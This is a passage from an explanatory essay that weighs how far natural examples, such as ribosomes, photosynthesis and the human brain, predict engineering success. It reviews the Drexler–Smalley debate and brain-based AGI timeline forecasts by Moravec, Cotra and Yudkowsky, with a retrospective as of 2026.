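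The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, attacked the idea in 2001. He pictured an assembler as a set of tiny fingers that pick up atoms one by one. He argued that because the fingers would also be made of atoms, too few would fit around a reaction (the "fat fingers" problem), and the atoms they picked up would stick to them (the "sticky fingers" problem).

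Their exchange of letters appeared in 2003 in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes work without them and that assemblers would too, by moving whole reactive molecules into position, where they would react through ordinary chemistry.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he wrote that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so they can't build anything that is unstable in water. Biology makes a wide variety of things, but it can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Assemblers would share these limits if they were like ribosomes, and if they weren't, Drexler would have to explain the new chemistry.

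Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Like ordinary factories, they would use conveyors and computer-controlled arms, which would bring molecules together instead of letting them drift in a liquid. Controlling the position of the molecules would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought this would work only for a "very, very short list" of reactions. He argued that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong product, and that a tool that could guide them properly would have to be very much like an enzyme, and so would need a liquid.

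Smalley was wrong that enzymes can work only in water. Alexander Klibanov had shown in the 1980s that some work in organic solvents with hardly any water. In a June 2004 letter quoted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he knew of no scientist who would endorse the claim that controlled chemistry requires water.

But Smalley had found a real gap in Drexler's argument. Drexler cited ribosomes to show that molecular machines are possible, then proposed machines that differ from ribosomes in almost every way. No living thing builds diamond or metal parts with dry mechanical arms. Ribosomes therefore don't show that such arms could work, though Drexler's calculations may.

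Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to look into the matter. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), found that simple molecular self-assembly, in which parts come together by themselves, was already useful in manufacturing. The committee didn't take a side on Drexler's more ambitious plans. It said that his arguments used accepted science, but that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems. The necessary tools existed only as computer models, and showing that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to make it. The committee recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations.

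Errors are a good example of what was hard to predict. If a machine makes a mistake with probability p each time it adds a part, the chance that a product with N parts is perfect is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᵖᴺ

An accurate ribosome inserts the wrong amino acid about once in 10,000 additions. At that rate, a protein with 300 amino acids has a 97% chance of containing no errors, but a product with a million parts would have a chance of e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Cells achieve much lower error rates when they copy DNA, because they correct mistakes. Only about one base in a billion ends up wrong, so very low error rates are possible, at least in water.

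Researchers have since built simple molecular machines. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a thread, picking up three amino acids and joining them in order. It took about half a day to add each one, whereas a bacterial ribosome can add around twenty per second. In 2012 a group in Australia used the tip of a scanning microscope to make a transistor from a single phosphorus atom in silicon. Biologists have also learned to design new proteins, the first stage of Drexler's plan, and to make ribosomes use amino acids that don't occur in nature. Nobody has built an assembler that can make most things, including copies of itself.

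### A natural example comes with conditions

The table counts the years from when someone recognised the natural process or proposed to copy it.

| | Conditions in nature | What people use | Time to a working version | Function matched? | Mechanism emulated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fixation | Mild, wet, little oxygen, slow | Hot reactors at high pressure | 27 years (1886–1913) | Yes | Only in laboratories |
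| Photosynthesis | Living cells that repair themselves | Silicon panels | 42 years (1912–1954) | For energy, not for cheap fuel | No |
| Fusion | Enormous mass, held by gravity | Magnets or lasers, and a different fuel | 106 years so far (since 1920) | Not for electricity | No |
| Molecular assembly | Water, a limited set of parts | Microscope tips, small synthetic machines | 45 years so far (since 1981) | Only for very simple products | In part |

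A natural example proves that something is possible under the conditions in which it occurs. The Sun proves that fusion can release energy in an object heavy enough for gravity to hold its fuel together. Ribosomes prove that a machine can build proteins to specification in water. Engineers who want the same result under other conditions need an argument, separate from the natural example, that the difference in conditions doesn't matter.

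Engineers succeeded at nitrogen fixation and solar power because they could use conditions that living things can't. No bacterium could survive the 450 °C of Haber's process, so evolution could never have produced it, and no plant can purify silicon for solar cells. Fusion is harder for engineers than for the Sun because a reactor has to work without the Sun's gravity.

Brains work under special conditions too. They are warm and wet, a body keeps them alive, and they need about twenty years of education among other people. A data centre has none of these conditions, but it has far more power, and its processors can exchange signals much faster than neurons. The existence of brains most strongly supports the possibility of a copy that keeps most of a brain's conditions, though the obstacles to making one are severe.

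The delays are much less informative. They range from 27 years to more than a century, and they depend heavily on when one starts counting. Jan Ingenhousz showed in 1779 that plants need light to produce oxygen, and if the count starts there, solar cells took 175 years instead of 42. The figures for fusion and assemblers are only minimums, because nobody knows when or whether those efforts will succeed. (Flight took about a century, counting from George Cayley's first design with fixed wings.)

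Four cases also make a poor sample. Even in a random sample, two successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, at 95% confidence. This sample isn't random. All four cases are famous, and fusion and assemblers are famous partly because they remain unfinished. People rarely think of the camera as a successful attempt to match the eye, because it no longer seems like a problem. A proper study would list natural abilities without looking at which ones engineers had matched, and then count the matches.

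### Which of these does AI resemble?

Factories and bacteria both fix nitrogen, and the ammonia they make is identical, so farmers don't care which it came from. Much the same is true of a proof or a translation, so AI engineers are free to use any mechanism that works. This is the best reason for thinking that AI doesn't have to resemble a brain.

Partial success is worth very little in fusion, unlike in AI. A reactor that returns 90% of the electricity it uses produces no surplus to sell. The first silicon solar cells were expensive and wasted most of the light, but they were good enough to power a satellite in 1958, and sales of each generation helped to pay for the next. AI has developed more like solar cells. Chess programs, translation software and chatbots were all useful long before anyone called them AGI.

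In another respect, AI researchers are worse off than fusion researchers, because nobody has a formula for general intelligence comparable to the one for fusion, which has specified the necessary combination of density, temperature and time since the 1950s. Fusion researchers could always say how far they were from the goal, and it still took them more than sixty years to get a gain above 1.

The solar panel is probably the closest parallel to AI overall. Panels greatly outdo leaves on the quantity engineers chose to improve, but they still can't do some things that every leaf does. Similarly, the AI systems of late 2026 far exceed most people at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but need vastly more text to learn from than a child does. Such gaps hardly matter for panels, because buyers want only electricity, but they could matter a great deal for AGI, which by definition must do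 nearly everything people can. If AI's remaining weaknesses are like a panel's inability to grow from seed, further success at what machines already do well won't remove them.

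## Does a natural example tell us when a machine will match it?

Birds had been flying for more than a hundred million years before the Wright brothers took off in 1903, and in 1003 they were just as good evidence that flight was possible. Brains are the same kind of evidence for AGI, and because they have existed throughout recorded history, they can't by themselves make it more likely to arrive in one decade than another.

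Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to AGI being physically impossible and spreads the other 50% evenly over the next ten decades, so that each gets 5%. If the existence of brains then convinces her that AGI is possible, each decade's probability rises to 10%. The 2030s remain as likely as the 2090s, because brains would exist whichever decade AGI arrived in. To go from claim 4 (people can build AGI with resources they could gather) to claim 5 (they will do so by a given date), she needs to know what is preventing engineers from building it and how fast that is changing.

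Forecasters who start from biology have usually said that engineers lack the computing power to match a brain. This explanation is convenient because forecasters can estimate a brain's computing power, measure a machine's, and extend the trend in machines until it reaches the estimate for the brain.

### Moravec's dates

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, stated the extra premise openly: "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." He had been comparing brains with computers since the 1970s. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he began by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, and estimated the brain's speed at about 10¹² operations per second. AI researchers had spent twenty years using computers that ran at 10⁶, so the estimate seemed horribly pessimistic to people. Moravec was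 more hopeful because the price of a transistor was falling a hundredfold every decade.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he raised the estimate to 10¹³ and forecast human-level AI for about 2010. He got the figure from the retina, which detects edges and movement before it sends signals to the brain. Robot vision programs do a similar job, so he could compare the two and scale the result up to the whole brain. In 1998 he repeated the calculation with a larger scaling factor:

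1. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports on its own patch of the image about ten times a second.
2. A program needs about 100 instructions to make one such report.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
5. So matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Step 4 assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing for its size as the retina does, which Moravec admitted was risky. Still, the answer is within a factor of ten of the figure Carlsmith favoured in 2020.

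In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec correctly predicted that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s. A graphics card that Nvidia began selling in 2022 for about $1,600 performs roughly 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

His date for intelligence itself had moved from 2010 to 2040 by 1999, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the magazine article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. His estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain had risen only tenfold since 1988, which would delay the date by about five years if computing costs fall a hundredfold per decade. Most of the delay must have had another cause, probably his new view that robots would have to develop in stages, roughly as animals had.

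The forecast for 2010 is the most useful because we can check it. In 2008 the IBM supercomputer Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a hundred times what Moravec had said a human mind needed, but nobody had human-level AI in 2010. The economist Robin Hanson had already questioned in 1998 whether researchers' progress depended on the speed of their computers. If it did, he asked, why not give supercomputers to a few of them and fire the rest?

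Moravec estimated the computing needed to run a mind, but not the computing needed to produce one. A computer as fast as a brain is useless without the right program. In machine learning, training produces that program, and training a large model takes far more computing than running it for a day.

### Cotra's anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore asked how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" model, one with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. This target differs somewhat from AGI, though people have used her dates for both. She split the problem into how many FLOP the training would take with the methods of 2020 and when somebody could afford them. Epoch AI, in a guide to her report, says she treats the brain as a "proof of concept" and then asks how much computing it took to "train" one.

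That question has no single answer. Did training your brain take one childhood, or half a billion years of evolution? Cotra worked out several answers, her biological anchors, and gave each a probability of being about right:

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity up to age 32, with an allowance for clumsier machines | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from episodes of about 30 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
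| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network, episodes of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network, episodes of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

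The lifetime anchor is the simplest. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to reach its most productive age, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought this far too low, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading, and children are born with instincts that a network lacks. She also had some evidence that manufactured things tend to cost between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much to produce as their natural counterparts. For these reasons, she multiplied the figure by a thousand. She then cut off the low end of the range, because a company would presumably have built such a profitable system already if it were that cheap. This raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

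For the neural network anchors, she used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the computing the model does per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴. The model needs K × Pᵅ training examples, where K and α are constants that she took mainly from experience with existing networks.

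H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Someone can check a guess at the next word within a second, but may need years to find out whether a business plan was good. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. This is why the three neural network anchors differ by a factor of ten million.

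The genome anchor starts from the fact that evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains, and a human genome contains only about 750 million bytes. If engineers could design a network that allowed a similarly compact search, with each example lasting years, training it would take about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra doubted that anyone knew how to design such a network.

For the evolution anchor, she multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁵ FLOP/s for all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, most of which belonged to tiny worms called nematodes. The result, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is towards the lower end of the totals that Shulman and Bostrom's estimate implies.

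Even the best-known forecast from biology was based mostly on machine learning. Its three neural network anchors, which have 65% of the weight, use one number from the brain and take almost everything else from the behaviour of AI systems. Only the lifetime and evolution anchors, which together have 15%, count computation that living things actually did.

### Working an anchor through to a date

Cotra then estimated when developers could afford the training. She expected computing to get cheaper, budgets to grow, and better methods to reduce the FLOP needed. The simplified version below uses single values where she used ranges, and takes the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

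She assumed that in 2025 a developer would spend $1 billion on the largest training run and that each dollar would buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That makes 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Afterwards, the budget doubles about every two and a half years, and so does the computing each dollar buys. By 2040 each has doubled six times:

4 × 10²⁶ × 2⁶ × 2⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP

Meanwhile, better methods halve the requirement every two years until they have reduced it a thousandfold. That also takes until 2040, when the requirement is 3 × 10³¹, still about 18 times what the developer can afford. Affordable computing by then grows fourfold every two and a half years, so the gap closes about five years later, in 2045.

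Now suppose the anchor is wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction:

| FLOP required with 2020 methods | Date of affordable training |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10³¹ | about 2035 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ | about 2045 |
| 3 × 10³⁷ | about 2066 |

If a machine needs a thousand times less computation than estimated, the date moves only ten years earlier, because exponential growth makes up large factors quickly. If it needs a thousand times more, the date moves about twenty-one years later, because by then methods have stopped improving and budgets, which Cotra capped at 1% of the largest economy's output, have stopped growing.

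With all the anchors and ranges included, the model gave about an 8% chance that the training would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra gave 2050 as her overall median in 2020 and brought it forward to 2040 in August 2022.

Hadshar also describes how the dates change when the growth rates change but the anchors don't. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years and the largest budget to double only every 8.4 years. Using their figures moves the model's median from 2050 to about 2090. They also expected the most expensive training run up to the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, which developers had already exceeded by 2023.

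### Twenty watts

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that using biology to forecast when AGI will arrive never works. He agreed that AGI would very probably come eventually, partly because human brains show that the problem has a solution. But he thought people almost never get the timing of a new technology right until it is about two years away, and often not even then.

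His main objection is easiest to see with energy. Nobody would conclude that AGI should arrive when engineers learn to supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in such different ways. Yudkowsky thought the same about computing:

1. Brains and AI programs use computing in radically different ways.
2. When two processes use a resource that differently, the amount one needs says very little about the amount the other needs.
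3. How much an AI program needs depends on the method, and researchers keep finding new methods.
4. So the brain's computing power, or evolution's, doesn't fix a date for AGI.

Cotra's defenders replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a prediction. They argued that training one enormous network is a brute-force route to powerful AI. If someone finds a cleverer route, AI will arrive sooner, so in their view the model gives something like a latest likely date. Epoch AI likewise calls it a "soft upper bound". Yudkowsky conceded that this had some merit, but he still thought the biological estimate was very little help in predicting when AI would arrive. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late.

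The reply works only if the brute-force route of training a brain-sized network for long enough with the methods of 2020 would produce the necessary abilities. The existence of brains doesn't establish that it would. Cotra put the chance that some anchor would be sufficient at 90%, but that estimate also rested largely on evidence about AI, namely that networks had already learned so much with far less computing than evolution used.

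But step 2 is too strong as a general rule. AI systems have improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more computing, whereas using more electricity doesn't by itself make a program more capable. If more computing reliably helps, the amount a brain uses is a sensible starting point for an estimate. Nobody knows, though, how many FLOP of training with today's methods are worth one FLOP in a child's brain. Cotra's allowances for this, such as the factor of a thousand in the lifetime anchor, were guesses, as she acknowledged ("somewhat arbitrarily").

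Averaging the guesses is a good way to cancel out random errors, but it doesn't help if the method that produced the guesses has no connection to the answer. The evolution anchor, for example, depends largely on the number of nematodes in the soil 300 million years ago, and it is hard to believe that this number has much to do with how much compute it takes to train a language model.

A model with this many adjustable inputs can also give people the dates they already expected. Kokotajlo recalled putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. When a critic suggested that the intuition had come first, he answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

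### Looking back from December 2026

In 2026, AI systems are somewhat closer to the anchors than they used to be. The table's figures for GPT-4 and later systems are estimates from the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*. The last row shows the capacity of one data centre in Abilene, Texas, not an amount anyone is known to have used.

| System | Year | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ |
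| GPT-4 | 2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 | 2024 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Capacity of the Abilene site | 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ |

Developers passed the raw lifetime figure of 10²⁴ years ago. Taken at face value, the 2026 figure is still below Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor and less than a thousandth of the next one up. But the anchors assume the methods of 2020, and methods have improved since. If each FLOP has become three times as effective every year, as Epoch AI estimates, six years of improvement multiply the total by about 700. In 2020 terms, then, the Abilene site could supply

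4 × 10²⁷ × 700 ≈ 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP

That is about 300 times the lifetime anchor, a third of the short-horizon anchor, and a ten-thousandth of the medium-horizon one. Nothing like a second industrial revolution had happened when developers passed the lifetime anchor, in about 2024 by this reckoning, so Cotra was probably right to give it only 5%. (It could also be that the economy takes years to respond to a model that is already good enough.)

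The evolution anchor looks much too high as a best guess. At 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the nervous systems of the ancient world would have performed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in under seven minutes. If engineers' methods were no more efficient than natural selection, that much computation should make the best models of 2026 only about as intelligent as the first jellyfish.

The dates were wrong mostly because the growth rate was wrong. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* went through the model's inputs one by one, using a 2025 review by John Crox. Crox had examined Tom Davidson's later model, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research. Both forecasters came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. They ignored that training runs would get longer, but this mattered less.

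Cotra's serious mistake was to underestimate how fast training methods would improve. She expected their efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, and it rose by about 200%. Her figure came mainly from a single study of programs that label photographs, which found that the computing needed to reach a fixed standard had halved every 16 months. She assumed even slower progress for a transformative model, where nobody could measure success as directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones where researchers have already found the obvious improvements. She had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

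Multiplying everything together, she and Davidson had expected effective computing to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and the actual figure was 10.7. We can redo the earlier calculation with that number. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so reaching the medium-horizon anchor requires growth by a factor of 10¹¹. At 10.7-fold a year this takes

11 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 10.7 years

which gives 2031 instead of 2045. An error of a thousandfold in the anchor now moves the date by only about three years. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model likewise gave 2030.

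Astral Codex Ten considers the biological anchors forecast partly vindicated. The forecast's basic assumption, that computing would drive progress and that progress would be fairly smooth, has held up well since 2020, and correcting one number nearly fixes it. The anchors turned out to matter less than expected because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so the medium-horizon anchor largely determines the result.

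That is fair, but the corrected model hasn't passed a test yet. Adjusting an input in 2026 and getting a date of 2030 produces a new forecast, which agrees with what many people in the field already believed. The medium-horizon anchor is also still four orders of magnitude away, so nobody knows whether reaching it would be enough.

Astral Codex Ten also considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours but AGI hasn't arrived. This conclusion seems hasty, because Cotra's horizon is the length of the episodes a model learns from, which needn't match the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Language models get most of their general knowledge from predicting the next word, a very short horizon, and some can now work on a programming problem for hours. If anything, this suggests that models can learn to do long tasks from short episodes,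 as several researchers had told Cotra they might.

Yudkowsky's timing has held up fairly well. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* noted in 2022 that he had offered half-serious even odds on 2030, and many forecasters have since moved their estimates closer to his. His reasons have held up less well so far. He expected new methods that would make the old measurements irrelevant, and the clearest candidate is the discovery around 2024 that models do much better if they can reason at length before answering. Some people count this as the kind of change he had in mind, but Astral Codex Ten argues that it is too small, since progress has continued along roughly the same lines.

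### What the forecasts of 2026 rest on

Hassabis, who expects AGI within two to three years, said in October 2026 that he was "updating nearer and nearer". In November Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind with him, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. Legg uses the term to mean, roughly, a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do.

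Panels of outside forecasters are much more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey on when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To meet the survey's demanding standard, a commercial system would have to beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

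| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this happens before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if it does | 2050 | 2047 |

The experts' dates assume that AGI arrives this century. On that assumption, they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Since the chance of its arriving this century at all is about 80%, the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. Anyone who finds Cotra's original median of 2050 no longer believable therefore disagrees with many experts, though they were answering a stricter question than hers.

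Legg and the panel disagree partly because they define AGI differently. A system could do what a typical person can and still fall well short of the best tenth of tax lawyers, architects and actuaries. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Hassabis also sets a high standard and still expects AGI by about 2029.

These people all knew already that brains exist, so when Hassabis says he is updating, he must be responding to other evidence, nearly all of it about AI systems. The superforecasters' estimates show this even more clearly. In 2022 the median superforecaster in Hadshar's tournament gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. In 2026 the panel's superforecasters gave it roughly 40% by 2047. The two groups and their definitions weren't identical, but the existence of human brains was known in both years, while ChatGPT and the AI developments that followed it came in between.

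The panel also forecast a direct measure of progress. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the longest software tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could manage tasks of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. A panel that underestimates progress over the next eight months may also be too cautious about the next twenty years, though an error on one benchmark doesn't show that its forecasts about whole occupations are wrong.

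Forecasters who build models have also moved from basing their estimates on the brain to basing them on a trend in what machines can do. The AI Futures Project credits Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Legg with pioneering forecasts based on the brain's operations per second, and Cotra with shifting the focus to the computing needed for training. Its own model uses METR's measurements to estimate how much effective computing an AI would need to take over programming from people.

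Such trends can mislead too. Success at software tasks that a computer can check may not carry over to jobs where nobody can check the answer for a year. The growth in computing that has made the anchors matter so little also depends on money. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that raw training computing grew about 3.5-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, and argues that this pace won't last beyond 2028. There was no sign of a slowdown in the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of the AI chips shipped by Broadcom, one of the main suppliers, doubled between the second and third quarters.

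### A rough scale

In about 2000, Legg and Kurzweil used the brain's computing power to forecast that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. If it does, their success will be impressive, but it will be hard to know how much credit the method deserves, because Moravec used the same method and predicted 2010.

The brain's existence still helps a forecaster by ruling out one outcome, that AGI never arrives because the laws of physics forbid it. The experts' remaining 20% must therefore cover other possibilities, such as AGI arriving after 2100, people choosing not to build it, a catastrophe that stops them, or a panel that can't agree on whether it has arrived.

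The natural example also gives a very rough idea of how much computation a machine might need. Cotra's figures run from 10²⁴ FLOP, for a single childhood, to 10⁴¹, for the whole of animal evolution. Without them, a forecaster in 2020 would have had little reason to prefer 10³⁰ to 10⁶⁰. How much uncertainty this range leaves about the date depends on how fast computing grows. At 10.7-fold a year, developers would cross the seventeen orders of magnitude in about seventeen years. If growth fell to twofold a year, they would take fifty-six.
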